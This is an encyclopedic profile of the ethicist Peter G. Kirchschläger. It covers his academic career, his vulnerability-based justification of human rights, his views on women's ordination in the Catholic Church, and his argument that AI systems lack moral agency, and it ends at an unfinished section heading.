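# Peter G. Kirchschläger, theological ethicist at the University of Lucerne

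## Training and academic posts

Peter G. Kirchschläger (also spelled Kirchschlaeger), born in Vienna in 1977, is a theologian and philosopher who holds the chair of theological ethics at the University of Lucerne in Switzerland and directs its Institute of Social Ethics. Outside theology, he is known mostly for proposing that the United Nations set up an agency to supervise artificial intelligence. In August 2026 Pope Leo XIV made him an adviser to the Vatican's development department, according to the Austrian Catholic news agency Kathpress (*Papst beruft Ethiker Kirchschläger in Entwicklungsbehörde*).

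Theological ethicists study right and wrong within theology faculties, using religious sources, such as the Bible and church teaching, together with philosophical argument. Social ethicists evaluate institutions, laws and economies as well as individual conduct. Kirchschläger came to both fields from biblical studies. He wrote his doctorate on the New Testament and formally qualified as an ethicist only in his mid-thirties.

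### Degrees

The main record of Kirchschläger's career is the German version of his official CV, the University of Lucerne's *Prof. Dr. theol. lic. phil. Peter G. Kirchschläger*. Library records such as Index Theologicus' *Kirchschläger, Peter G. 1977-* agree with it on the main posts, but they provide little independent confirmation because the librarians drew on the same university page and Wikipedia.

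Kirchschläger studied theology and Jewish studies in Lucerne, in Jerusalem and at the Jesuit-run Gregorian University in Rome, and took a licentiate in Lucerne in 2001. The licentiate was the usual first degree at Swiss universities before they adopted bachelor's and master's degrees, and the University of Lucerne translates it as "MA" in the English version of his CV. He took a second licentiate, the "lic. phil." in his title, at the University of Zurich in 2003 after studying philosophy, religious studies and political science.

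Between the two degrees he took an intensive course in entrepreneurship at Babson College, a business school near Boston. A prize from the Swiss Gebert Rüf Foundation paid for it. The European Forum Alpbach's *Prof. Dr. theol. Lic. Phil. Peter G. KIRCHSCHLÄGER*, a speaker profile from an annual conference in the Austrian Alps, lists him among the winners of an essay contest tied to a management symposium at the University of St. Gallen. He attended the symposium in eight years between 1997 and 2007. So he was already interested in companies and markets, which recur in his later ethics, while he was still studying scripture.

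He did his doctoral work in Zurich from 2004 to 2008 as a project of the Swiss National Science Foundation, the country's main public funder of research. He spent the academic year 2005–2006 at the University of Chicago Divinity School on grants from the same foundation and two smaller ones. He received his doctorate in 2008 from Zurich's theology faculty, which is Protestant. He did the rest of his Swiss theological training and teaching at the Catholic theology faculties of Lucerne, Fribourg and Chur.

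### The book on John's Gospel

In *Nur ich bin die Wahrheit* ("Only I Am the Truth"), a book of some 350 pages, Kirchschläger (2010) examined what Christians can discuss with Jews and Muslims if they believe Jesus's words in the fourteenth chapter of John's Gospel. Jesus there calls himself the way, the truth and the life, and says that nobody reaches the Father except through him. The book's subtitle mentions both the claim to absoluteness of Christ as John portrays him and the conversation between the religions.

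Kirchschläger's book is his published dissertation, slightly revised and expanded. Jean Zumstein, a New Testament scholar at Zurich, supervised the dissertation, and library catalogues still class the book as a thesis.

Most of it is close reading. Kirchschläger first reconstructs the setting in which he thinks the Gospel took shape, the city of Ephesus, with its emperor cult and its Jewish community. He compares what writers of roughly the same period, among them Seneca, Epictetus, Plutarch and the Jewish philosopher Philo of Alexandria, wrote about truth. He finds no sign that John borrowed from any of them. They shared a cultural world, and the Gospel defines its own position by distinguishing it from theirs. For each of seven passages, he then gives the Greek text, a translation, a comparison with similar passages in the Gospel and a verse-by-verse commentary. The passages run from the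 prologue, where "grace and truth" come through Jesus Christ, to the trial at which Pilate asks what truth is.

His argument rests mainly on his reading of the fourteenth chapter, where Jesus speaks of being one with the Father. Kirchschläger takes this to mean a unity of function and relationship, in which Son and Father have the same interests and act together. He does not read it as a statement about a shared essence. On this view, the truth is God's, and people can recognise and reach it in Jesus.

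He also reads the Gospel's fierce arguments with "the Jews" as arguments within Judaism. In his account, the community behind the text was a Jewish renewal movement that accused other Jews of failing to recognise their own messianic tradition. He does not excuse the polemic, and he finds an anti-Judaism in John's picture of Christ because this Christ claims to represent the only true tradition.

Christians and Jews can return to dialogue by talking about God. John's Christ points away from himself to the one who sent him, the God whom Israel already worships, so the two faiths have a common subject even where they disagree about Jesus. Kirchschläger calls the resulting position "relatively absolute", which seems to mean that the claim binds believers without reservation, while they accept that it does so from within their own faith. He develops this position within Christian theology, drawing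 on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's thinking about religious doctrine in modern societies.

The functional reading relies on the sayings in which Jesus is in the Father and the Father in him. But John's "I am" sayings also echo the divine name in Exodus and God's declarations in Isaiah that there is no other, and it is hard to reduce those to a common programme of action. The same echo complicates the charge of anti-Judaism, because if John took his exclusive language from Isaiah, exclusiveness alone cannot make it anti-Jewish. The closing chapter also narrows "the religions" of the subtitle to Judaism and Christianity, where an appeal to the same God is most plausible, and it is much less clear what the argument offers to a Buddhist.

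Still, he remained concerned with how someone can defend their religiously rooted convictions to people who do not share the religion. In his next large project, on the justification of human rights, he put that question to secular readers as well.

### From Fribourg to Yale

In 2012, Kirchschläger received his habilitation in theological ethics, with a focus on social ethics, from the theology faculty of the University of Fribourg. The habilitation, traditionally required for a professorship in German-speaking countries, is awarded for a second major piece of research after the doctorate and qualifies a scholar to teach independently and hold a chair. He also gained the title of Privatdozent, which is for scholars who have the right to teach but no chair.

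His CV from these years is crowded, and the titles mean quite different things.

| Years | Institution | Post | What kind of post |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–2015 | Chur University of Theology, Switzerland | Chair ad interim | Stand-in for a chair |
| 2013 | University of Technology Sydney | Visiting scholar | Research visit |
| 2013–2014 | Katholieke Universiteit Leuven, Belgium | Guest professor | Guest teaching |
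| 2013–2017 | Raoul Wallenberg Institute, Lund, Sweden | Fellow | Fellowship |
| Since 2014 | University of the Free State, Bloemfontein, South Africa | Research fellow | Fellowship |
| 2015–2017 | Yale University | Visiting fellow | Fellowship |
| 2015–2017 | University of Lucerne, theology faculty | Research fellow | Fellowship |
| 2015–2019 | Leuphana University, Lüneburg, Germany | Guest lecturer | Guest teaching |
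| Since 2017 | University of Lucerne | Full professor | Chair |
| Since 2023 | ETH Zurich | Visiting professor | Visiting professorship |
| Since 2024 | Global Ethic Institute, Tübingen, Germany | Visiting fellow | Fellowship |

Kirchschläger's chair at Lucerne is the only one he has held in his own right. At Chur, a small Catholic theological college in eastern Switzerland, his German title was *Lehrstuhlvertretung*, meaning that he did the work of a chair without holding it. He started there a year before his habilitation, and from 2013 he was also the college's dean of research. This was probably the most substantial of his early posts, since he carried out a professor's duties for four years and also helped run the college.

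A fellowship of this kind typically gives a scholar an affiliation, colleagues and a library, with few fixed duties, and one person can hold several at once. In 2016 Kirchschläger had four, in Lund, in Bloemfontein, at Yale and in Lucerne, as well as the guest lectureship in Lüneburg. They are evidence of a wide network more than of rank, so a speaker profile that lists Yale next to Lucerne can give the wrong impression. The choice of institutions does show where his work was heading. The Raoul Wallenberg Institute in Lund specialises in human rights and humanitarian law, and he had co-founded a centre for human rights education in Lucerne in 2007.

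Kirchschläger regularly teaches a seminar called "Management and Ethics" at the Global Ethic Institute in Tübingen, according to the institute. The institute continues the "global ethic" project of Hans Küng, the Swiss Catholic theologian who argued that the world's religions already share a core of moral norms and that peace between nations depends on their recognising it. Küng's idea is closely related to the question in the 2010 book, though the book starts from doctrine rather than conduct.

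### The chair and the institute in Lucerne

Kirchschläger has been *Ordinarius*, or full professor, of theological ethics in Lucerne since 2017. His chair and the Institute of Social Ethics work as a single unit, whose field is research and teaching in moral theology and social ethics, according to the University of Lucerne's *Institute of Social Ethics ISE*. Moral theology is the older Catholic name for the study of how a Christian should live. Its standard subjects include conscience and the virtues, and Kirchschläger has published on both, including long articles on prudence and courage. However, his listed research interests are mostly in social ethics: technology, human rights and children's rights, business and finance, politics, and the relation of ethics to law.

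Much of what the institute does is teaching and events for people beyond the theology faculty, and most of it dates from his arrival. By the University of Lucerne's account he founded three programmes:

- the Lucerne Summer University: Ethics in a Global Context, begun in 2017 under the patronage of UNESCO, the UN's organisation for education, science and culture
- the Lucerne Graduate School in Ethics, begun in 2018
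- a master's degree in ethics, begun in 2023, of which he is director of studies

The next summer university, a short gathering held in spring, runs from April 30 to May 5, 2027, and its theme is building a global network for "sustainable responsibility". The master's degree is the largest step of the three for the university, because it makes ethics a degree subject in its own right rather than one part of the theology curriculum. The institute also holds a Hans Küng lecture in November. Azza Karam, a former head of the interfaith organisation Religions for Peace, gave it in 2024, and the institute announced the journalist Gilda Sahebi as the speaker for 2026.

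Kirchschläger's teaching has a method attached to it, which he set out in the textbook *Ethical Decision-Making* (2023). A German edition appeared in the same year and reached a second edition in 2026. He wrote it for decisions at every level, from private life to organisations and politics. The University of Lucerne's *Professorship of Theological Ethics and Social Ethics* summarises the method in four steps, whose initials, with the M of "moral" thrown in, spell SAMBA:

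1. See and understand the reality.
2. Analyse the reality from a moral standpoint.
3. Be the ethical judge.
4. Act accordingly.

Suppose a clothing company learns that one of its suppliers employs fourteen-year-olds. The managers would first find out what work the children do, for how long, and what would happen to them if the orders stopped. They would then identify what is morally at stake, such as the children's rights, the families' income and the company's own part in the children's employment. After that, they would reach a judgement and give reasons for it, and they would then be obliged to act on it.

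Catholic readers will recognise an older sequence, "see, judge, act", which the Belgian priest Joseph Cardijn taught to groups of young workers in the early twentieth century and Pope John XXIII recommended in a 1961 encyclical. The main difference is that SAMBA puts a separate stage of moral analysis between the facts and the judgment. This is a sensible safeguard, since people often jump straight from description to conclusion. But SAMBA does not supply the standard by which to judge, which readers have to find in Kirchschläger's work on human rights. Two managers could follow all four steps conscientiously and still disagree about the supplier if one puts the children's rights first and the other the families' income.

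### The post at ETH Zurich

His visiting professorship at ETH Zurich, the Swiss federal institute of technology, matters more than his other affiliations for his standing in debates about AI. He has held it since 2023 alongside his chair at Lucerne. It is based both at a professorship in a field between brain research and machine learning and at the ETH AI Center, which his CV describes as one of the largest centres in the world for research on "so-called" artificial intelligence.

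The University of Lucerne's CV for Kirchschläger calls the host professorship *Neuronales Lernen und Intelligente Systeme* in German and "Neuronal Learning and Intelligent Systems" in English. This is almost certainly the "Neural Learning and Intelligent Systems" group at the Institute of Neuroinformatics, which ETH runs jointly with the University of Zurich. The difference in names looks like a matter of translation.

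Kathpress wrote in August 2026 that Kirchschläger was the first theologian to be a visiting professor at ETH. The agency gave no source, but the claim appears in the closing biographical paragraph of an article based on an interview with him, so it may well come from him or his institute. It is plausible, because ETH is a university of science and technology without a theology faculty, and few theologians would have been candidates. For the same reason, being the first is weak evidence of how he compares with other theologians. It is more informative that a group working on learning in brains and machines took in an ethicist.

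## His justification of human rights

Kirchschläger spent several years organising conferences and courses on human rights before he published a theory of them. He co-founded and co-directed the International Human Rights Forum Lucerne and the Centre for Human Rights Education at the city's teacher-training university, according to the University of Notre Dame's Kellogg Institute. The Forum also produced books, including one on human rights and religions that he co-edited and a 2010 volume on digitalization. According to the University of Lucerne, he sat on the board of the Swiss Centre of Expertise in Human Rights from 2011 to 2015. This centre was a university network that preceded Switzerland's national human rights institution.

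He also advised on the UN Declaration on Human Rights Education and Training, which the General Assembly adopted without a vote in December 2011. In a footnote to *Adaptation* (2015), an article on human rights and religions, he describes himself as a consultative expert throughout the declaration's preparation. The declaration, which does not bind states, aims for a society in which people know their own rights and their responsibilities towards the rights of others. He wrote about it in a German human rights journal in 2012 and published an article on human rights education as a human right in itself in 2018.

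In the same article, Kirchschläger recalls a remark that the French philosopher Jacques Maritain reported in 1948. People with opposed world views said they agreed on a list of rights, "but on condition that no one asks us why". Diplomats can work on that basis, but it is harder for teachers because their pupils are likely to ask why.

### The problem of the 2013 book

In *Wie können Menschenrechte begründet werden?* ("How Can Human Rights Be Justified?"), published the year after his habilitation, Kirchschläger looked for a justification that religious and secular people could both accept. He thinks human rights need one because they restrict freedom. If I have to respect your rights, I can no longer do certain things, and anyone who takes my autonomy seriously should give me a reason. He makes this point again in *How can we justify human rights?* (2016).

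He takes his standard from the legal philosopher Peter Koller, under which a moral principle is rationally justified if everyone affected could accept it, given their full equality and ability to decide for themselves. This is a thought experiment, but it rules out several kinds of justification. A parliament's ratification of a treaty gives people in other countries no reason to accept human rights. Historians can explain how human rights came about, but not why they are valid. Religious justifications can move believers deeply, but people outside the religion may find them hard to follow.

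He is also wary of justifications that begin with a positive human characteristic, such as reason, because people who lack it might then lose their protection. So he argues *ex negativo*, from the fact that no human being is secure against harm.

### From vulnerability to rights

Kirchschläger gave the argument an article of its own in *Das Prinzip der Verletzbarkeit als Begründungsweg der Menschenrechte* (2015) and a short newspaper version in *Zum Schutz von allen* (2018). The fullest recent statement is in a book chapter, *Verletzbarkeit und Menschenrechte* (2023). It runs roughly as follows:

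1. A person becomes aware that she can be harmed. She is healthy today but knows that she could fall ill tomorrow.
2. In doing so, she notices that she is the one who would suffer the harm. She acts, decides and suffers as an "I", which he calls the first-person perspective, and she can relate to herself, which he calls self-relation.
3. She sees that her first-person perspective and self-relation are themselves vulnerable.
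4. She realises that she shares her vulnerability with all other people.
5. She realises that they also have their own first-person perspectives and self-relations, and that nobody could live a human life without these.
6. She wants to survive and to live as a human being, but does not know whether or when harm will come. The most reasonable and advantageous solution for her is to protect herself with rights and, since everyone is equal in this respect, to grant the same rights to everyone.

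These rights are meant to prevent harm where possible and to compensate for it where it happens anyway, for example through medical care for the sick. They also come with duties, since everyone else has the same rights. Kirchschläger's principle of vulnerability is the moral claim that everyone's first-person perspective and self-relation must be protected.

The first five steps are mostly description, and few readers will object to them. Rights appear only at the end and are justified by prudence. They work a bit like insurance, in that it makes sense for everyone to join because nobody knows who will need it.

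But people do know something about their risks. A dictator with an army and private doctors, for example, knows that they are better protected than most people. Kirchschläger borrows Thomas Hobbes's point that the weakest can harm even the strongest by intrigue or by joining forces with others. This shows that the dictator is not safe, but not that universal rights are the dictator's best protection. More bodyguards might seem more effective.

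Kirchschläger himself answers two objections to this step. Some people seek suffering for religious reasons, and others think it irrelevant to their salvation, so they would seem to have no reason to want rights. He replies that their freedom to hold such convictions is vulnerable too. This is a good answer for freedom of belief, but it gives an ascetic little reason to want a right to health care.

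The other objection is that it may not be prudent to keep one's side of the agreement if nobody enforces it. He again appeals to uncertainty, arguing that equal rights remain the best solution because people cannot foresee their own situation. This reply seems weaker, because uncertainty gives me a reason to want other people to respect rights, but not obviously a reason to respect them myself when I could get away with a violation.

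He could answer both the dictator and the free rider with Koller's standard, which requires people to consider principles as equals. The dictator could not then bargain from a position of strength. But the argument would then depend mostly on the assumption of equality, and prudence would add much less than it first appears to.

### Facts and norms

Kirchschläger argues against biological justifications of human rights on the ground, familiar in moral philosophy, that no statement about how things are can by itself establish how they ought to be. In the 2023 chapter he says that vulnerability in itself has no moral quality. In his view, people have human rights because they reflect on their vulnerability, recognise what they share and grant each other rights, which he calls a decision of the moral community.

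He does not commit the fallacy in its simple form, because his premises include a wish (to survive and live as a human being) and a decision. But a wish and some prudence yield only conditional advice, such as "if you want to be safe, support human rights", whereas human rights, as he understands them, hold unconditionally. And if they rest on a decision, one can ask what would be wrong with a community that decided to leave some people out. He can reply that the people left out could not rationally accept this, but that again assumes that they count as equals.

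A defender of human dignity would say that the missing premise is dignity, the equal worth of people that makes harming them wrong and not merely unfortunate. Kirchschläger believes in human dignity and has a theological account of it, but he leaves it out of the six steps, presumably so that secular readers can follow them. Meyers (2021), in *Human Rights and the Vulnerability of Rights-bearers*, starts instead from the common view that human rights secure people's ability to act autonomously. She argues that vulnerability is part of this ability, so respect for persons has to include respect for their vulnerability. She needs no step from prudence to morality, but she has to assume from the outset that autonomous agency deserves respect.

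### Which goods deserve protection

Not every injury calls for a human right. Kirchschläger begins with historical experiences of suffering and injustice, and then applies eight criteria.

| Criterion | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Fundamentality | People need the good to survive or to live as human beings |
| Universality | There are rational reasons to protect it for everyone, everywhere and always |
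| Inalienability | Nobody can acquire or lose the right |
| Justiciability | A legal system could enforce the right |
| Multidimensionality | The right makes sense in law, politics, morality and history |
| Categorical character | Nobody has to meet any conditions to have it |
| Equality | Everyone can enjoy it without distinction |
| Individual validity | A person can hold it independently of any group |

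Medical care qualifies fairly easily as a human right. People need it to survive, anyone anywhere may fall ill, and a court can order a hospital to treat a patient. A partner's love does not qualify, because no court could enforce a right to it, even though losing it can hurt more than a broken leg and some would say that a life without love is hardly a human life.

About half of the criteria exclude very little, because they describe the form that any human right takes. Almost any claim can be worded so that it is inalienable, unconditional and equal for all. Which claims qualify therefore depends mostly on fundamentality, and "to live as a human being" can be interpreted broadly or narrowly. Kirchschläger has applied the model to the right to own property and, in a 2021 article, offered an ethical justification of a human right to music. A right to music is less eccentric than it sounds,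 since the Universal Declaration of Human Rights already includes a right to take part in cultural life, but a sceptic may still take it as a sign that the criteria are too easy to meet.

He leaves the list of human rights open because people may face new kinds of injustice that require new rights. He later relied on this in his work on digital technology.

### A newborn child and a dog

Kirchschläger writes that people hold human rights because they engage with their vulnerability and become aware of their first-person perspective. Taken literally, this excludes people with the most severe mental disabilities, as well as newborns, who are about as vulnerable as human beings can be but cannot reflect on it. This is awkward for him because he chose to argue from vulnerability in order not to exclude people who lack some characteristic. He even quotes the bioethicist Barry Hoffmaster, who considers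 vulnerability more basic than rationality because some human beings never become rational.

His best reply is probably to separate the people who grant rights from the people who receive them. Adults capable of reflection decide to grant rights to all human beings. His categorical criterion supports this, since nobody has to meet a condition to have rights, presumably not even being able to reflect.

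Prudence may not give adults a reason to extend human rights to everyone. It gives them a reason to protect people with dementia, because they may develop it themselves, but no adult is at risk of becoming a newborn again. Most adults care about children, but out of affection or a sense of justice rather than self-protection under uncertainty.

A dog raises the opposite problem, because it can be hurt and is arguably more aware of its surroundings than a newborn. Kirchschläger holds that the principle of vulnerability distinguishes human beings from all other living beings. He quotes the philosopher Ludger Honnefelder, for whom other animals simply live, while human beings lead their lives, guided by reasons and by purposes that they choose. That may well separate an adult from a dog, but a newborn cannot yet lead a life in this sense. A criterion based on this ability would therefore exclude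 newborns, and one based on the ability to suffer harm would include dogs. To include newborns and exclude dogs, he has to give weight to being human as such, or to the life that a child will normally grow into, and neither is among the six steps.

This argument is about who holds human rights. It does not imply that people may treat animals as they like, because people can have duties to animals on other grounds.

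### Adaptation

Even if the argument succeeds, religious believers may regard human rights as secular and foreign. Kirchschläger developed the model he calls adaptation partly for them. In this model, believers leave the content of human rights unchanged but explain and justify them in the language of their own religion.

He contrasts this with "interpretation", which allows the content to change. His main example is the 1990 Cairo Declaration on Human Rights in Islam, which makes all the rights it lists subject to sharia. He criticizes the 1993 Bangkok Declaration, in which Asian governments insisted on each country's right to determine its own political system, on the same grounds.

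Kirchschläger gives a Christian example of adaptation that draws on his training in biblical studies. According to Genesis, God created human beings in his image. The Hebrew word for "image" was also used for statues that represented an absent king, so he reads the passage as giving people the task of representing God by taking care of one another and of creation. He connects this with the commandment to love one's neighbour and with Paul's statement that in Christ there is neither Jew nor Gentile, slave nor free, male nor female. Kirchschläger admits that Paul wrote this about the baptised, but he thinks the New Testament as a whole points towards including all people. Christians can therefore justify human rights by starting from Genesis, while atheists can start from human vulnerability.

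Kirchschläger describes the relationship between human rights advocates and religious communities as one of "reciprocal critique". Advocates may criticise religious communities that commit or tolerate violations, and religious communities may criticise advocates, for instance when they concentrate on political rights and neglect social and economic ones. But religious critics must stay within the limits that human rights set. They can ask advocates to be more consistent, while advocates can ask religious communities to change their practices and even some of their teaching.

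Kirchschläger thinks religions lose little by this, because he believes that no religious truth requires anyone to violate human rights. He states this in passing, without argument, and a religious conservative would reply that it assumes what is in dispute. The claim is also in slight tension with his own book on John's Gospel, in which he found anti-Judaism in the evangelist's picture of Christ.

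### The Catholic Church

His own church, which admits only men to the priesthood, is the hardest case for adaptation. In 2016 Kirchschläger published an article on human rights and canon law, the Church's internal law, in an issue of the Catholic journal *Concilium* on how to revise that law. In December 2018 the Swiss Catholic news site kath.ch reported his remarks on women's ordination and the duty of the state.

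Other Catholic theologians raised similar concerns. Bucher, in *Menschenrechte in der katholischen Kirche*, had called the Church's internal human rights problem impossible to overlook and traced it to the Church's view of the sexes, clerical hierarchy and lack of a separation of powers. In *Menschenrechte statt Privilegien*, Adrian Loretan of the University of Lucerne warned that any account of priestly power that ignores human rights makes future abuses of power more likely.

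John Paul II taught in *Ordinatio Sacerdotalis* (1994) that the Church cannot ordain women because Christ himself settled the matter by choosing whom he wanted, and his successor confirmed that the Church had received no authority to do otherwise, as the Catholic weekly CIG (2019) recounts in a critical article. An essay in Herder-Korrespondenz's *Gleich, aber anders* (2018) also defends the rule, arguing that ordaining only men is not unjust as long as this does not become a pretext for keeping women from all influence.

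Kirchschläger has a general reply to arguments for exclusion, drawn from the Swiss debate about votes for women. He lists ten arguments that opponents used, among them that politics was incompatible with motherhood, that women did not want the vote, that the country had done well without it and that outsiders should not interfere. He points out that people in very different cultures use the same arguments whenever they want to deny someone rights, so the claim to a unique tradition is false. This reply works well against appeals to custom, but less well against the popes, who say that they lack the power to change the rule. To answer them, he would have to dispute their theology or hold that the state need not accept a theological reason for unequal treatment.

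In a 2019 essay for the theological website feinschwarz.net, Kirchschläger argues that states must ensure that churches respect human rights, since nobody gives up their rights by entering a church. His argument is general enough to cover ordination, though he does not discuss it there.

The obvious objection is that religious freedom protects a church's right to choose its own clergy. The United States Supreme Court took this view unanimously in *Hosanna-Tabor* (2012), when it barred a teacher who counted as a minister from suing a Lutheran school for discrimination. Basic rights are also traditionally claims against the state, but *Der Zugang der Frauen zu religiösen Leitungsämtern* notes exceptions, such as employees' right to enforce equal pay against private employers.

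Kirchschläger argues that religious freedom belongs to individuals first. A church's collective freedom derives from theirs, so it cannot justify violating the rights of its members. He adds that members' freedom to leave does not justify such violations either. Religion is usually tied to family and culture, which makes leaving very hard, and if the liberal members left, the illiberal ones would gain influence. He cautiously compares this to a workplace, where the state would not ignore a violation just because the victim could find another job.

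This is persuasive for violence, coercion or sexual abuse. It is incomplete for ordination, because he first needs to show that the rule excluding women violates a human right. By his own criteria, a right to become a priest looks doubtful, since few people need the priesthood to survive or to live as human beings. A better argument is that the Church should not exclude people from the office because of their sex, even if nobody has a right to it. But Catholics who want a church with an all-male priesthood also have the individual freedom he puts first, and he would have to explain why non-discrimination overrides their claim.

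Much also depends on how the state would intervene. He mentions mild forms, such as mediation and an active policy on religion. Most Swiss cantons help recognised churches raise taxes, and they could attach conditions to that privilege without telling any bishop whom to ordain. Adaptation is a slower route from inside the Church, in which Catholics would argue for women priests from their own sources, perhaps beginning with Paul's "neither male nor female".

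## How he came to write on digital technology and AI

Kirchschläger turned to robots and AI in 2016, after more than a decade of work on the Bible, religions and human rights. He had already co-edited one book about digital technology as a human rights question, and he kept that approach when it became his main subject.

### From the 2010 volume to the 2021 book

The human rights forum in Lucerne published a book a year, each on a different theme. It began with terrorism in 2004 and went on to business, education, children, the environment and religions. In 2010 the theme was digitalisation. Kirchschläger co-edited that volume and co-wrote its twelve-page introduction, according to the University of Lucerne's list of his publications. The next book was about migration, and he also turned to other subjects.

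| Year | Title (translated where German) | Kind of text |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Human Rights and the Digitalisation of Everyday Life | Edited volume |
| 2013 | Human Rights as an Ethical Basis for Science | Journal article |
| 2016 | Digitalisation and Robotisation of Society from a Theological-Ethical Perspective | Online essay |
| 2017 | Robots and Ethics | Article in a law journal |
| 2017 | Automation of Mobility | Online essay |
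| 2017 | The Talk of "Moral Technologies" | Online essay |
| 2019 | Superintelligent Systems and the Core Principle of Human Dignity | Book chapter |
| 2020 | Artificial Intelligence and the Complexity of Ethics | Article in a theology journal |
| 2021 | Digital Transformation and Ethics | Book |

By 2017 Swiss trade magazines were interviewing him about whether self-driving cars have a conscience. The *Neue Zürcher Zeitung* ran an interview under the headline "We will be inferior to the machines, as pets are to us today". He was discussing these subjects before the fashion that began with ChatGPT's release in November 2022, although robots and self-driving cars were already fashionable in 2017.

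In *SRF NEWS Tagesschau* (2026), a University of Lucerne notice about a television report on him, his institute states that he has researched the ethics of AI "for decades". His publications support a claim of one decade. Including the 2010 volume would extend that to sixteen years, but its title suggests that it was about everyday digital technology rather than AI in particular. He also co-edited volumes on stem cells in 2003 and on research on human beings in 2005, so "for decades" would be fair for the ethics of science. The institute may have treated the two subjects as one.

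In the articles discussed below, Kirchschläger explains why technology needs ethics, but not what drew him to it personally. His publications show that digital technology was at first one of several subjects to which he applied human rights. In the same years he also applied them to multinational companies, sport, health care for migrants and "nudging", the practice of steering people's choices without forbidding anything. In the title of a 2018 article he called human rights a "hermeneutic key", an aid to interpretation, for the basic ethical questions of the century.

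*Digital Transformation and Ethics* (Kirchschlaeger, 2021) brought this work together in 537 pages. It opens with more than thirty endorsements under the heading "Reviews", from people as different as the artist Ai Weiwei and Cardinal Peter Turkson, who then headed the Vatican department that Kirchschläger now advises. One is from Benjamin Grewe of the Institute of Neuroinformatics in Zurich, almost certainly the institute where Kirchschläger's ETH post began two years later. The endorsements show how wide his contacts already were, but they are poor evidence of how scholars received the book.

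### Human rights as a standard for machines

In *Ethische KI?* (2022), Kirchschläger proposes human rights as the ethical standard that should guide technology, because he thinks the principle of vulnerability justifies them to everyone and because they protect people's freedom to live differently from one another. In his 2024 essay *Künstliche Intelligenz und ihre ethische Dimension*, he adds that they are only a minimum standard, so they leave plenty of room for innovation.

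He calls AI "data-based systems", and those that meet this standard "human rights-based data-based systems". The standard covers a product's whole life, from mining the raw materials through design, manufacture and sale to its use, or to a decision not to use it. A chatbot that gives harmless answers would still fail the standard if the people who mined the metals for its chips worked in conditions close to slavery. He cites his 2013 article on science for this idea, which makes that article the clearest link between his work on human rights and his work on AI.

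Automated traffic is his most detailed example. He expects fewer traffic jams, because automated cars would coordinate their speeds, and fewer accidents, because software does not get tired or distracted. He also cites an estimate that about a tenth of today's cars could provide the same mobility if people shared them. But automated cars would collect a lot of data about where people go, and he thinks existing models of automated traffic violate the right to privacy.

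He would tie data to a purpose, so the operator could use them only to run the traffic and could not sell them. He compares the operator to a doctor, who needs intimate information about her patients but may not sell it. Passengers may not sell their own data either, even for a cheaper ride. This ban is harder to reconcile with his view that human rights protect self-determination, since it would stop adults from making a bargain they might want. He could reply that nobody can give up a human right, and that poorer passengers would be under the most pressure to sell.

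### Why he thinks machines cannot be moral agents

Engineers and philosophers sometimes speak of "moral technologies", and Kirchschläger thinks the phrase tempts people to hand over decisions that they should make themselves. He accepts that machines can follow moral rules and act on them, and that they can help people with ethical decisions. What they lack is *Moralfähigkeit*, or moral capability. In the 2022 article Kirchschläger gives three reasons:

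- **Conscience.** A person's conscience brings together what is objectively required and what she has experienced with particular people in a particular situation. Machines have nothing comparable.
- **Freedom.** People design and build machines and decide which norms they learn. Even a self-learning system goes back, as he puts it figuratively, to a first line of code that a human being wrote.
- **Autonomy.** In Immanuel Kant's sense, autonomous beings recognise moral rules for themselves and bind themselves to them. A machine can set itself rules to become more efficient, but it does not ask whether everyone affected could accept them as equals. This is Koller's standard again, from his justification of human rights.

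For the same reason he writes "self-driving" and not "autonomous" cars.

He also doubts that anyone could translate ethics fully into code. Aristotle described a virtue, *epieikeia*, that corrects a law where its general wording doesn't fit the case. For example, a driver who crosses a solid line to let an ambulance through breaks a rule for the sake of what the rule protects. Kirchschläger thinks only people can do this and write better rules afterwards. His argument works best against programs that apply a fixed list of rules. Developers train today's language models on vast numbers of examples, including exceptions, so a model may well handle the ambulance case correctly. He would reply that the model still doesn't understand why crossing the line is right.

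### An accident with a self-driving car

In a 2023 interview with *SonntagsZeitung*, *Einige KI-Firmen verletzen die Menschenrechte*, Kirchschläger said that engineers can train a car not to run people over, but could equally train it to reach its destination as fast as possible and drive over anything in its way. The car would follow the second rule just as consistently, without noticing that anything was wrong. He concluded that it makes no sense to punish a car for an accident by cutting off its power or scrapping it, and that people have to take responsibility.

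Suppose such a car kills a pedestrian on a dark road. Perhaps the engineers trained it on too few night scenes, the managers knew this and released it anyway, and the licensing authority never asked for a night test. Each of them could have acted differently, but on Kirchschläger's account the car could not. In a more recent interview, Kathpress' *Ethiker Kirchschläger* (November 2026), he said that after an accident one should look for the responsible people, companies and institutions. He said states must also answer for such systems, and warned against putting the whole burden on individual users.

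Finding a culprit may be harder than this suggests. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that the makers of a learning machine cannot always predict what it will do, and that it is unfair to blame them for what they could neither foresee nor control. Kirchschläger concedes part of this. He told Kathpress that even researchers often cannot trace how a system reached its result, so he treats explainability as a condition of accountability and legal protection. A state could also make companies pay for any harm their cars cause, whether or not they were at fault. This would compensate the pedestrian's family but would not show that anyone was morally to blame.

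His appeal to the first line of code is the weakest part of his argument. Nobody chooses their genes, their mother tongue or the first rules their parents teach them, so if an origin outside oneself rules out freedom, human beings are not free either. He needs to identify an ability that people develop and machines do not. In 2014 he wrote about China Keitetsi, a former child soldier who later campaigned against the use of children in war. Adults had trained her to fight, and she came to reject what they had taught her. Her case illustrates the freedom he has in mind much better than the line of code does. Chatbots also refuse some instructions, but he would say they do so only because developers trained them to. That plausibly describes present systems, but it does not prove that no machine could ever do more.

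In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), the philosopher Luciano Floridi and the computer scientist Jeff Sanders argued that something can be a moral agent without free will, mental states or responsibility. They define an agent as a system that interacts with its surroundings, can change its state without an outside trigger and can adapt its own rules of behaviour. They call it a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or harm. In their view, such a system can be accountable for harm, in the sense that it is the source, without being to blame. People can then respond by modifying, disconnecting or deleting it.

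On this view it does make sense to scrap the car, but to protect other pedestrians rather than to punish it. Kirchschläger could agree with that, and Floridi and Sanders do not claim that the car deserves blame. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what to call a moral agent. The choice of words still has consequences. Jennifer Herdt, a Christian ethicist at Yale, warns in her endorsement of the 2021 book that talk of "artificial moral agents" can hide the fact that people are giving up their responsibility. A carmaker in court, for example, would prefer to discuss the car's decisions rather than its own. Floridi and Sanders's concept is useful for engineers who want to evaluate a system's behaviour without first settling whether it has a mind, but Kirchschläger's is safer for deciding who should answer for a death.

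### Data-based systems

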